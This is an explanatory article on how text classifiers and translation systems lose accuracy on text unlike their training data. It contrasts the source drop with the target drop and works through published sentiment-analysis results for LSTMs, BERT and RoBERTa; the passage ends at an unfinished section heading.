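# Out-of-domain accuracy gaps in text classification and translation, and what in-domain benchmark scores say about deployed reliability

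## What does a benchmark score measure, and what is a text domain?

A text classifier assigns labels to pieces of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a product review. Classifiers and translation systems mostly learn from examples that people have labelled or translated, and they tend to make more mistakes on writing unlike those examples. Researchers call this drop in accuracy an out-of-domain accuracy gap. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, often don't reveal the gap because the test text usually comes from the same collection as the training text.

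In the IBM paper *Accountable Error Characterization*, Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021) trained a neural network on 8,531 sentences from film reviews, each labelled negative, neutral or positive, and then ran it on 11,664 tweets about airlines. It labelled 60.09% of the tweets correctly. Its errors included neutral labels for a customer "now on hold for 90 minutes" and for one who reported that the plane smelled like onion rings. Annotators had marked 63% of the tweets as negative, so a program that labelled every tweet negative would have scored higher than the network. Misra and colleagues report no score on held-out film reviews and none for a network trained on tweets, so readers cannot calculate either the source drop (the fall from the in-domain score) or the target drop (the shortfall against a model trained on the new domain).

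### What a held-out score estimates

To get an in-domain score, developers shuffle a labelled collection and set aside a fixed share, perhaps a fifth, as the held-out test set. They train the model only on the rest, the training set, and then count how many test items it gets right. This method is called a random split, and *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) describes it as still the default in machine learning.

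The reasoning behind it is sound as far as it goes. Let P stand for the distribution that produced the collection, that is, the probability of meeting each text X together with each label Y. The quantity of interest is the probability that the model f labels a new draw from P correctly:

A_P(f) = Pr(f(X) = Y), with (X, Y) drawn from P.

After a random split, every test item is a draw from P that the model has not trained on, so the share of correct answers is an unbiased estimate of A_P(f). Airline tweets come from a different distribution Q, and the relevant accuracy for them is A_Q(f). Without a further assumption about how Q relates to P, a high A_P(f) is compatible with any value of A_Q(f).

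A benchmark score is an estimate with a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for language model tests. With accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If a classifier gets 92% of 2,000 held-out film reviews right, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000) = 0.0061, so the interval is 92% plus or minus 1.2 points. This margin accounts only for chance in which film reviews ended up in the test set. Testing on 200,000 film reviews would shrink it to about 0.12 points but would still not measure accuracy on airline tweets.

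Even for film reviews the interval may be too narrow, because the formula assumes independent items but test items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several reviews by one critic. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *Thumbs up?*, an early paper on sentiment classification, used fewer than 20 reviews per author in each category so that a few prolific reviewers would not dominate the collection.

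NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, distinguishes two meanings of an accuracy figure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval above is for generalized accuracy, so which questions it applies to depends on what counts as similar.

A benchmark score may not hold even for new text from a similar source. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with new samples that any user would expect a model to handle, such as news from another agency, tweets from the following day and headlines from a later year. The random split gave better results on all seven tasks. In one task, which was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model made 81% fewer errors than random guessing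 on the random split and 45% fewer on new samples, although both sets of sentences came from books.

However, *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), which tested programs that divide words into their meaningful parts, found that scores from random splits held up when the new test samples were also drawn at random. One type of model averaged 0.80 out of 1 on both the old and new test sets. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a score from a random split predicts performance on further random draws, and next year's headlines are not a random draw from this year's.

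Larson and Shah measured how much the choice of train-test split alone can change a score. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two labels, a simple classifier scored 89.3% on a random split. When they filled the test set with the sentences farthest from the average, the score fell by 29.1 points, even though all of the text was still film reviews. But text can also differ greatly from the training data without being harder to classify. Another split, whose halves differed in sentence length, did not lower the score, although a second classifier could tell the halves apart almost perfectly. The model was about equally accurate on short and long sentences.

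### What counts as a domain

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define a domain as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over texts and labels. The training data come from the source domain, the model is used in the target domain, and a domain shift is any difference between the two distributions. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, define a domain more narrowly as the distribution of the texts, P(X), and treat the relation between text and label as part of the task. The joint definition suits questions of reliability better, because wrong answers matter to a user whichever part of the distribution changed.

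Neither definition settles where one domain ends and the next begins, and everyday usage is loose. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016), Barbara Plank called "domain" an overloaded term. Researchers use it for topic, genre, register (the level of formality a situation calls for) and medium. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) lists fiction, letters, telephone calls and government documents among its examples, and treats a change of time period as closely related to a change of domain. Very often researchers simply treat a dataset as a domain, even though datasets mix different kinds of text. Ramponi and Plank point out that researchers have almost universally treated the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of newspaper text, as pure news, though it also contains reviews and some prose.

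The text that deployed systems receive can also differ by month, type of user and place. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, grouped real requests to OpenAI's models in these three ways and compared the groups with MAUVE, a similarity measure on which values near 0 mean little overlap. Requests from different periods averaged 0.54, and requests from different places averaged 0.05. Models trained on one group's requests lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons against models trained on requests like the test ones. This loss rate does not measure how much accuracy fell.

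People cannot always tell domains apart either. For *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) hired 12 annotators to sort 9,124 sentences into 11 genres, such as fiction, interview and textbook, with three annotators labeling each sentence. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for five-sentence passages. The majority vote matched the recorded source of the text 67.7% of the time for sentences and 81.1% for passages. All three annotators labeled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. Annotators agreed less when choosing among 100 fine-grained topics, with a kappa of 0.42 for sentences and 0.38 for passages.

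A domain label such as "fiction" identifies where a text came from, but is only a rough guide to what the text is like. The size of a reported accuracy gap therefore depends partly on how the researchers defined their domains. Two studies that both train on reviews and test on social media may differ greatly in how similar their training and test texts are.

### Three ways a domain can change

Probability theory allows the joint distribution to be written in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y), and each factor can move separately. Three cases matter most:

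- The inputs change (covariate shift). P(X) moves and P(Y | X) stays: customers write about luggage instead of plots, but a complaint is still negative.
- The label frequencies change (label shift). P(Y) moves and P(X | Y) stays: a storm grounds flights and the share of complaints doubles, though each complaint reads as before.
- The meaning of the label given the text changes (concept shift). P(Y | X) moves: "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara.

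The mascara example comes from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, which calls a change in meaning "label shift". Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use that term only for a change in label frequencies.

A change in label frequencies can change an accuracy score even if the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of positive texts right and 80% of negative ones. It scores 87.5% on an even mix and 83% on a stream that is four-fifths negative. This kind of change is comparatively easy to handle. Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate the new frequencies from a classifier's own outputs on unlabelled text, provided that the texts within each label have not changed. A change in meaning can't be detected from unlabelled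 text, so somebody has to label examples from the new domain, or at least tell the model which domain the text comes from.

In practice, changes of domain tend to mix the three. The subject matter changed between the film reviews and the airline tweets, and the share of negative items rose from 39% to 63%. An overall accuracy of 60% does not show how much each change affected the result.

### The tasks and their scores

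Most of the evidence on domain shift discussed here comes from three tasks. The first is sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion, sometimes with a neutral option. Film reviews became popular training material because they were convenient. According to *Thumbs up?*, large collections were already online and the reviewers' star ratings served as labels, so nobody had to annotate the texts by hand. The paper predicted that its methods would carry over to other domains "as long as sufficient training data exists". This prediction is about training again on new text, not about applying a finished model to that text.

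In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, or neutral if the premise does not settle it. In an example adapted from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023), the premise "I thank my mother, Anna, Smith and John" entails the hypothesis "I thank four people". Removing the first comma makes Anna the mother, which leaves three people and changes the label to contradiction. The hypothesis "I thank them every year" would be neutral. Models can reach the right label through shortcuts, which are features that predict it in the training data but not in general.

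Machine translation has no fixed set of labels. The output is a sentence, and many different sentences may be correct.

Accuracy, the share of items labeled correctly, is the natural score for the two classification tasks, but it can make a weak model look good when one label dominates. F1 guards against this by combining two measures for each label. Precision is the share of items given the label that actually have it, and recall is the share of items with the label that the model found: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The earlier program that calls every airline tweet negative has an accuracy of 63%. Its precision on the negative label is 63% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 77%, but its F1 on each of the other two labels is zero. The average F1 over the three labels, known as macro-F1, is 26%.

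The traditional score for translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in a human reference translation. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the score if the output is too short. If the reference is "the flight was late again" and a system produces "the flight was delayed again", four of the five words match, as do two of the four pairs, one of the three triples and neither of the four-word sequences, so a good translation scores low. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over a whole test set, and a difference in BLEU between two test sets can reflect the texts and their references as well as the system.

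### Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting

Current models first learn to predict words in very large amounts of general text, a stage called pretraining. Developers can then fine-tune a model for one of these tasks by continuing to train it on labelled examples, which changes its parameters. Alternatively, they can use few-shot prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged and puts a few worked examples in the input before the text that needs an answer.

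The meaning of "in-domain" depends on whether a model is fine-tuned or few-shot. For a fine-tuned model, Calderon and colleagues count a domain shift when the test text comes from a different domain than the labelled training data. For a few-shot model, they compare the domain of the test text with that of the worked examples in the prompt, of which there are four in their main comparison. Those examples fit the model to a domain much less closely than thousands of training items do. Both kinds of model are also pretrained on text that developers often do not publish. A set of airline tweets may be new to the fine-tuning data or the prompt but still have been in the pretraining text, and outside researchers usually cannot check.

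## How is the loss from a change of domain measured?

Suppose a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews gets 90% of held-out film reviews right but only 75% of a set of tweets. It may have learned patterns that hold in film reviews but fail in tweets. The tweets may also be harder, and even a classifier trained on tweets would get many of them wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers need a third score, from a model trained on the target domain, here tweets.

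### Three scores and two drops

Calderon and colleagues compare three scores for each pair of domains:

- SS, the source in-domain score: training on the source, testing on held-out source text.
- TT, the target in-domain score: training on the target, testing on held-out target text.
- ST, the cross-domain score: training on the source, testing on the target.

The two drops are differences between these scores:

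source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Adding and subtracting TT in the first line shows how the two are related:

source drop = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT) = target drop + (SS − TT)

The term SS − TT compares two models, each on its own domain, so it does not measure transfer. When the target domain is harder, the term is positive, and the source drop exceeds the target drop by that amount even if the model transfers perfectly.

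Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. Its source drop is 15 points in both cases. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C, so the first model's target drop is 5 points on B and −5 on C. Of the 15 points lost on B, 10 come from B being harder than A. C is 20 points harder than A, and the model trained on A does better there than the model trained on C.

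*Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) used an earlier name for the target drop, the transfer loss, and described it as the standard measure in domain adaptation, the field that tries to fit models to new domains. The paper defined it as the error rate of the source-trained model minus that of a baseline model trained on the target, which equals the target drop if both models are of the same type. Research on robustness, meaning how well a model holds up without such fitting, has mostly reported the source drop alone.

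*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts (differences between real sources of data), uses photographs of wheat fields to explain why a reference score from the target is preferable. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed wheat heads are harder to detect. A detector trained on European fields might do worse on North American ones just because the wheat there is denser, which would also make detection harder for a detector trained in North America. Testing both detectors on the same fields removes this difference in difficulty. The same approach helps in translation, where TT and ST share test sentences and references but SS and ST do not.

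### What the signs of the two drops mean

Each drop can be positive or negative, which gives four scenarios. The scores in the table are invented, and the first two rows repeat the example of domains B and C.

| Source drop | Target drop | SS | TT | ST | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (15) | Positive (5) | 90 | 80 | 75 | The model does worse than at home, and worse than a target-trained model |
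| Positive (15) | Negative (−5) | 90 | 70 | 75 | The target is hard, and the source-trained model copes with it better than a target-trained one |
| Negative (−10) | Positive (10) | 70 | 90 | 80 | The score rises, but a target-trained model would do much better |
| Negative (−10) | Negative (−5) | 70 | 75 | 80 | The model beats both in-domain scores |

A loss is easiest to miss when the source drop is negative and the target drop is positive. The developer sees the score rise from 70 to 80 on the new text, although a model trained on that text would make half as many errors. When the source drop is positive and the target drop is negative, the developer sees a large fall and may pay for labelled target data that would not help. Both drops can be negative when, for example, the source has cleaner labels or more varied examples than the target.

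Published scores show how much the two drops can differ. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) reports macro-F1 scores for an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text word by word, trained on SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) or Yelp (reviews of local businesses). Subtracting these scores gives the drops.

| Trained on | Tested on | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop |
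|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IMDB | 81.7 | 87.4 | 71.9 | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| SST | Yelp | 81.7 | 96.0 | 68.7 | 13.0 | 27.3 |
| IMDB | SST | 87.4 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 87.4 | 96.0 | 41.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| Yelp | SST | 96.0 | 81.7 | 80.4 | 15.6 | 1.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 96.0 | 87.4 | 84.5 | 11.5 | 2.9 |

The shift from Yelp to SST has the second-largest source drop of the six and the smallest target drop. The network trained on Yelp lost 15.6 points on SST, but a network trained on SST itself scored only 1.3 points higher there, not much more than the variation between training runs. The shift from SST to IMDB has the smallest source drop, but its target drop is 15.5 points. Ranking the shifts by source drop would therefore misidentify which ones have the most to gain from training on the target domain.

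The two columns of drops still have the same average, 17.7 points, because when a study covers every pair of domains in both directions, each domain is the source as often as it is the target. The average of SS therefore equals the average of TT, and the difficulty terms cancel. The choice of measure matters for individual shifts and for studies that test in only one direction, but it matters little when domains are equally hard. When trained and tested on the same category of Amazon reviews, the same LSTM scored between 67.2 and 67.9 on each of three categories, and for the pairs of categories with reported scores, the two drops never differed by more than 0.7 points.

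The same drop in accuracy points can reflect different relative increases in errors. To compare domains of unequal difficulty, Glorot and colleagues proposed dividing the error rate of the source-trained model by that of a model trained on the target domain, then averaging this ratio over all source-target pairs. A rise in error rate from 5% to 10% and a rise from 25% to 30% are both losses of 5 points, but the ratios are 2.0 and 1.2.

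### Harder text or poor transfer?

Calderon and colleagues measured the source drop and the target drop on seven tasks, with 21 models and more than 14,000 domain shifts. Fine-tuned and few-shot models both did worse when the domain changed. But a large source drop often occurred because the new domain was harder rather than because the model transferred poorly, so they recommend reporting the target drop as well.

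The LSTM scores include a clear exception, in which the largest source drop came from testing on Yelp, even though Yelp had the best in-domain score of the three collections.

Transfer may still lower performance substantially even where differences in difficulty explain which source drops are largest. For example, if every shift had a target drop of exactly 10 points, differences in difficulty would account for all the variation in source drop, but every model would still lose 10 points.

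Testing two models on the same examples ensures that harder test data cannot explain a gap between them. *WILDS* does this for four of its image datasets, comparing a model trained on the source domain with one trained on a mixture of source and target, both tested on the target. On the three datasets scored by accuracy, the model trained on the mixture did better by 9.9, 13.7 and 16.3 points.

### Why challenge sets overstate the loss

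A challenge set is a test set that researchers build or select because models find it hard. Researchers usually report a high score on the original benchmark and a much lower one on the challenge set, and the difference is a source drop. Unless the challenge set comes with training data, they can't calculate TT, the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain, and the set's intentional difficulty counts as a failure to transfer. Averaging over several challenge sets doesn't remove this problem, because each comparison is between an ordinary benchmark and a harder set. This is why Calderon and colleagues object to measuring robustness with challenge sets and source drops alone.

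How far the objection holds depends on the challenge set. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took natural language inference models trained on the MultiNLI benchmark and fine-tuned them on a small number of examples from each of several challenge sets. If a hundred examples close the gap between benchmark and challenge-set accuracy, the models were capable of handling the material but their original training data lacked it. If the gap remains, the material is hard for that type of model.

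Two of the sets added a meaningless phrase to the hypothesis. One added "and true is true" to increase its word overlap with the premise, and the other added "and false is not true" to introduce a negation. With 100 examples, one of the models closed more than 90% of the gap on both sets and stayed accurate on the original benchmark. Training on the target would therefore have given a score close to SS, so the source drop was only slightly larger than the target drop for these two sets.

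Spelling errors produced the opposite result. Fine-tuning barely narrowed the gap, even for a version of the model that read individual letters. The misspelled text was hard for these models whatever they had trained on, and a source drop would have wrongly included that difficulty in the loss from the change of domain.

A numerical reasoning dataset shows how the target drop can also mislead. One model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, which is hardly enough to learn arithmetic, and its score on the original benchmark fell substantially. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the dataset's examples had "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and that 95% of those were labeled neutral. A program with three such rules scored above 80%. Shortcuts can raise TT, as they can any in-domain score, and a model trained on this dataset would have a high TT for that reason. The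 target drop would then count as a loss the accuracy that the source-trained model lacks because it hasn't learned the shortcut.

These models were from 2016 and 2017, and adding a few target examples to a source-trained model only approximates training on the target. Even so, the experiment rules out discounting all challenge-set results alike. For someone who wants to know how far a benchmark score will mislead them about the challenge text, the source drop isn't an overstatement, because it is the difference between the score they expected and the one they got, whatever the cause.

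### Few-shot models

For a few-shot model, the worked examples in the prompt take the place of the training data, so TT is the score with examples from the target domain and ST is the score with examples from another domain.

Calderon and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to score higher in-domain, but few-shot models often did better when the domain changed. A developer who chose between the two by in-domain score could therefore pick the one that does worse on text from a new domain.

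A small drop is less informative for a few-shot model, though, because a few worked examples fit a model to a domain only loosely. Swapping them for examples from another domain should not change its answers much. A model that ignored its prompt examples altogether would have a target drop of zero at any level of accuracy, so a high score across domains counts more in a few-shot model's favour than a small drop.

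### What the target drop requires

To measure a target drop, somebody has to label enough target text to train a second model, and a developer with that much labelled text could deploy the second model instead. The measure is therefore mainly useful in research, where it can show what happens on average to people who lack such data. Even researchers often have too little target data to use it. *WILDS* doesn't use a model trained purely on the target for any of its ten datasets, because the source domains hold most of the available data. Where there is enough target data, it instead trains a model on a mix of source and target data. This may understate the loss a little, since a model that has to fit both domains can do worse on the target than one trained only on the target.

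Open-ended requests have no correct label, so Seegmiller and Preum used a stronger model's answers to real requests as training data. They trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts in total and covered 192 combinations of training and test conditions. Their head-to-head comparisons use the same logic as the target drop, because both models answer the same requests and only one was trained on requests of that kind.

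The two training sets must also be the same size. The large Amazon collection that Glorot and colleagues used had 10,625 training reviews of books and 362 of automotive products. A model trained on the book reviews might beat one trained on the automotive reviews because it had seen 29 times as many examples, and the target drop would then be negative even if the change of domain did harm. The smaller benchmark from the same collection avoids this problem because each of its four domains has 1,600 training reviews.

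The type of model must stay the same too. Glorot and colleagues compared their own method, trained on the source, with a simpler baseline trained on the target. For each of the four target domains, their method beat the baseline when trained on one of the sources. The loss was negative in those cases because their method was better, so it doesn't show that the change of domain improved anything.

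A developer who has enough labelled target text for a test, but not for training, can still learn something about the cause of a source drop. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split it into three parts. Let P be the source distribution and Q the target, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected error on an input x when the label follows the source or the target. Let S be a distribution over inputs that are common in both domains. Then

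error on Q − error on P = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]),

where E_S, for example, means the average over inputs from S. The middle terms cancel in pairs, so the equation always holds.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the parts with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The first part is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people the model often got wrong in West Virginia. The second is large if people with the same recorded characteristics are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia. The third is large if the model does badly on kinds of people who were rare in the West Virginia data. The possible remedies are, in the same order, to give more weight to some of the existing examples, to collect new labels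 or more information about each person, and to collect examples of the groups that were rare.

To estimate S, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, and give the most weight to inputs it can't clearly assign to either. They tested the method on census tables and satellite images. It may work less well for text, because a classifier can often separate domains such as film reviews and tweets almost perfectly, which leaves few shared inputs to compare. The parts also don't replace the target drop, since none of them measures how well a model trained on the target domain would do.

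To estimate how many errors to expect, a user needs ST itself rather than any of these comparisons. In the example with domains A, B and C, the target drop is 5 points on B and −5 on C, but the model gets 25 of every 100 items wrong on both. ST is also the easiest of the three scores to obtain for somebody who already has a trained model. With 400 labelled tweets and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 4.2 points.

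ST is still an average over the target domain, and some target texts are much less like the source than others. *Depth F1* (2024) recalculates the F1 score on target texts that are progressively less similar to the source. One system in its tests labelled Yelp reviews using similar reviews of baby products, films and mobile phones as worked examples in the prompt. Its score dropped sharply as the Yelp reviews became less like those sources, while the scores of some other models stayed level or rose. One of the least similar reviews was extremely positive and contained the words "there is culture in Las Vegas". A reader would easily recognise it as praise for a concert hall, but it has little in common with a review of a phone.

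## How much accuracy do sentiment classifiers lose on other kinds of text, and why?

Much of the research on this question uses a collection of Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances from *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007). People express approval differently for each of these, and labelling reviews of every kind of product is impractical, so Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira proposed using unlabelled reviews to learn which words in one category correspond to which words in another.

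*Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) gives an idea of the loss without such help. It used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 27,677 reviews from the four categories. Accuracy fell by as much as 10 points when the classifier was trained on one category and tested on another.

### Words that change their meaning or disappear

A linear classifier learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words it finds:

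score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is 1 if word j occurs in the review and 0 if it doesn't, wⱼ is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. The classifier labels the review positive if the score is above zero.

Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) give "packed with fascinating info" and "plot is very predictable" as typical praise and criticism of books. Suppose a classifier trained on book reviews has learned weights of +1.5 for "excellent" and −1.8 for "predictable", with b = 0. It would give "excellent oven, predictable heat" a score of 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 and label the review negative, although the customer is satisfied. If "leaks" never appeared in the book reviews, the classifier would have no weight for it and would give the complaint "the lid leaks" a score of zero.

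Other words are no longer relevant in a new kind of text, but the classifier still gives them the same weight. *Modular Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Card and Jurafsky, 2022) lists the words that mattered most to a logistic regression trained on Amazon reviews. "Broke", "defective" and "refund" pointed to a negative review, and "comfortable" and "compliments" to a positive one. Few film reviews contain these words. "Returned" also counted as negative, which makes sense for a product such as a kettle, but a film review might use the word to describe a soldier who returned from a war.

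The same lists contain "awful", "boring", "excellent" and "wonderful", which mean much the same in a review of almost anything. These shared words are why accuracy usually falls by some points and not to the level of guessing. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) puts this formally by dividing a text into semantic features s, such as "best", and background features g, such as "movie" or "book". If the two are independent and the background has nothing to do with the label y, then

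p(y | text) ∝ p(s | y) p(g | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y),

because p(g | y) is the same for every label and cancels. A classifier that had learned this relation exactly would lose nothing when only the background changed.

Real classifiers fall short of this for two reasons. Some words, like "predictable", carry sentiment that depends on the topic, so the two kinds of feature aren't independent. And a classifier trained on limited data gives weight to background words that happened to occur more often in positive reviews. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* used 30,000 word features but had fewer than 8,000 reviews in each category, so such coincidences could easily occur.

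### What pretraining changed

Pretraining gives a model some knowledge of words that never occur in its labelled examples. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, measured how much this helps when the style and length of reviews change. They trained models on either SST-2 (short excerpts by professional film critics) or IMDb (full-length reviews by ordinary viewers) and tested them on both.

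The simplest model was a bag of words, which ignores word order. The LSTMs started from word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from unlabelled text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors. Word2vec and GloVe are two sets of such vectors. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are Transformers, in which the representation of a word also depends on the words around it. The scores are accuracies in percent.

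| Trained on | Tested on | Bag of words | LSTM, word2vec | LSTM, GloVe | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 73.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 92.8 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 85.9 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 78.3 | 63.7 | 79.9 | 87.6 | 91.0 |

Averaged over the two directions, accuracy fell by about 7 points for the bag of words, 18 and 8 for the two LSTMs, 4 for BERT Base and 3 for RoBERTa. The LSTMs did better than the bag of words on familiar text but lost more when the text changed. In-domain scores also hid a large gap between the two LSTMs, which differed only in their word vectors. The two were 1.4 points apart on held-out IMDb reviews but 16.2 points apart on the critics' sentences.

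*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, which reported the earlier LSTM scores on film and Yelp reviews, also tested BERT on the same three collections. BERT lost an average of 5.3 points over the six shifts, compared with 17.7 for the LSTM. When both were trained on IMDb and tested on Yelp, BERT scored 91.0 and the LSTM 41.0. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports an average loss of 3.7 points for RoBERTa on these collections. The drops below are calculated from the published scores, which are F1 for BERT and accuracy for RoBERTa.

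| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, source drop | BERT, target drop | RoBERTa, source drop | RoBERTa, target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IMDb | 5.8 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| SST | Yelp | 2.2 | 9.0 | −0.6 | 3.8 |
| IMDb | SST | 5.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Yelp | SST | 10.1 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 8.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

RoBERTa's source drops range from −0.6 to 9.3 points, but its target drops all lie between 2.3 and 4.9, so most of the variation in the source drop comes from how hard the collections are. The loss is easiest to miss when accuracy rises on the new collection, as it did in the shift from SST to Yelp. RoBERTa trained on SST scored 93.8% on held-out SST sentences and 94.4% on Yelp, but the model trained on Yelp scored 98.2% there, making about a third as many errors. Some of that advantage may come from the amount of training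 data, since *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* used 476,000 training reviews from Yelp and only 6,920 sentences from SST.

RoBERTa's accuracy losses were small even though the three collections are plainly different. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a logistic regression on word counts could tell any two of them apart almost perfectly.

It is less clear why pretrained Transformers transfer better. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that higher accuracy alone doesn't explain it, because a model can become more accurate without narrowing the gap. The amount of pretraining text can't be the whole explanation either, since GloVe learned from roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT from only about 3 billion. The researchers suggest that the variety of the text and the method of pretraining both play a part. Reading words in context probably helps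 too, since it lets a model treat "predictable" differently when it describes a plot and when it describes an oven.

### How far apart the domains are

Smaller changes of subject often reduce accuracy very little. Hendrycks and colleagues divided Yelp restaurant reviews into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food, then trained classifiers on one cuisine and tested them on the others. RoBERTa's accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.4 points. The bag-of-words model lost as much as 7.6 points, when trained on Italian restaurant reviews and tested on Chinese ones, but 5.0 of those points arose because the Chinese restaurant reviews were harder for it to classify even when it was trained on them. The target drop was the other 2.6 points.

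Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT Base to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, from one to five. The model transferred well between men's, women's and baby clothing, but did badly when trained on baby clothing and tested on music.

The number of labels seems to matter as well. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* also trained BERT to label Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments as negative, neutral or positive. The average loss between these categories was 7.6 points, compared with 5.3 between SST, IMDb and Yelp, even though all the Amazon reviews came from one site. The neutral label is the likely reason. The versions of SST and IMDb used here leave out neutral texts, so the models only have to separate clear praise from clear criticism. Real customers also write lukewarm reviews, so tests on two-label collections may understate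 the loss in deployment.

*A Two-Stage Framework with Self-Supervised Distillation For Cross-Domain Text Classification* (2023) returned to the four categories from 2007 and compared six training methods. With RoBERTa, all six correctly classified between 93.9% and 94.8% of electronics reviews after training on book reviews, and between 91.9% and 93.1% of book reviews after training on kitchen appliance reviews. These scores leave little room for a large loss in accuracy, at least on reviews that are clearly positive or negative.

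However, averages over training runs can hide failed runs. When BERT was trained on the other three categories and tested on electronics, four of the methods scored between 92.8% and 94.0%. The other two averaged about 85%, with a standard deviation of more than 19 points. Four runs at 93.5% and one at 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, would produce almost exactly those figures.

### Training on several kinds of text

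Commercial and academic sentiment tools often learn from more than one kind of text, and their users usually can't see the training data. Chen and colleagues simulated this situation with five collections: tweets about airlines, general tweets, Amazon book reviews, IMDb reviews and SST sentences. For each collection, they trained a model on the other four and tested it on the one left out. For comparison, they trained a model on all five and tested it on the same texts.

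| Model | Trained on all five | Trained without the test collection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.6% | 64.9% | 10.7 points |
| RoBERTa | 83.7% | 78.9% | 4.8 points |

This loss is close to a target drop, although the model trained on all five also learned from the other four collections.

RoBERTa lost an average of 4.8 points across the five collections, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The loss varied so much that a user with a sixth kind of text can't rely on losing about 5 points.

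Training on several collections still helped. RoBERTa got only 62.2% right when Chen and colleagues trained it on one collection and tested it on the other four, compared with 80.3% in a similar test after training on four. Part of this improvement may come from having more examples. The 62.2% is also far below RoBERTa's scores when it was trained on one of the review collections SST, IMDb and Yelp and tested on another. The most obvious difference is that two of the five collections here contain tweets.

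A small amount of labelled text from the new domain recovered most of the loss. Further training on 250 examples from the held-out collection raised RoBERTa from 78.9% to 83.1%, close to the 83.7% it reached when trained on all five collections.

### Losses that come from the labels

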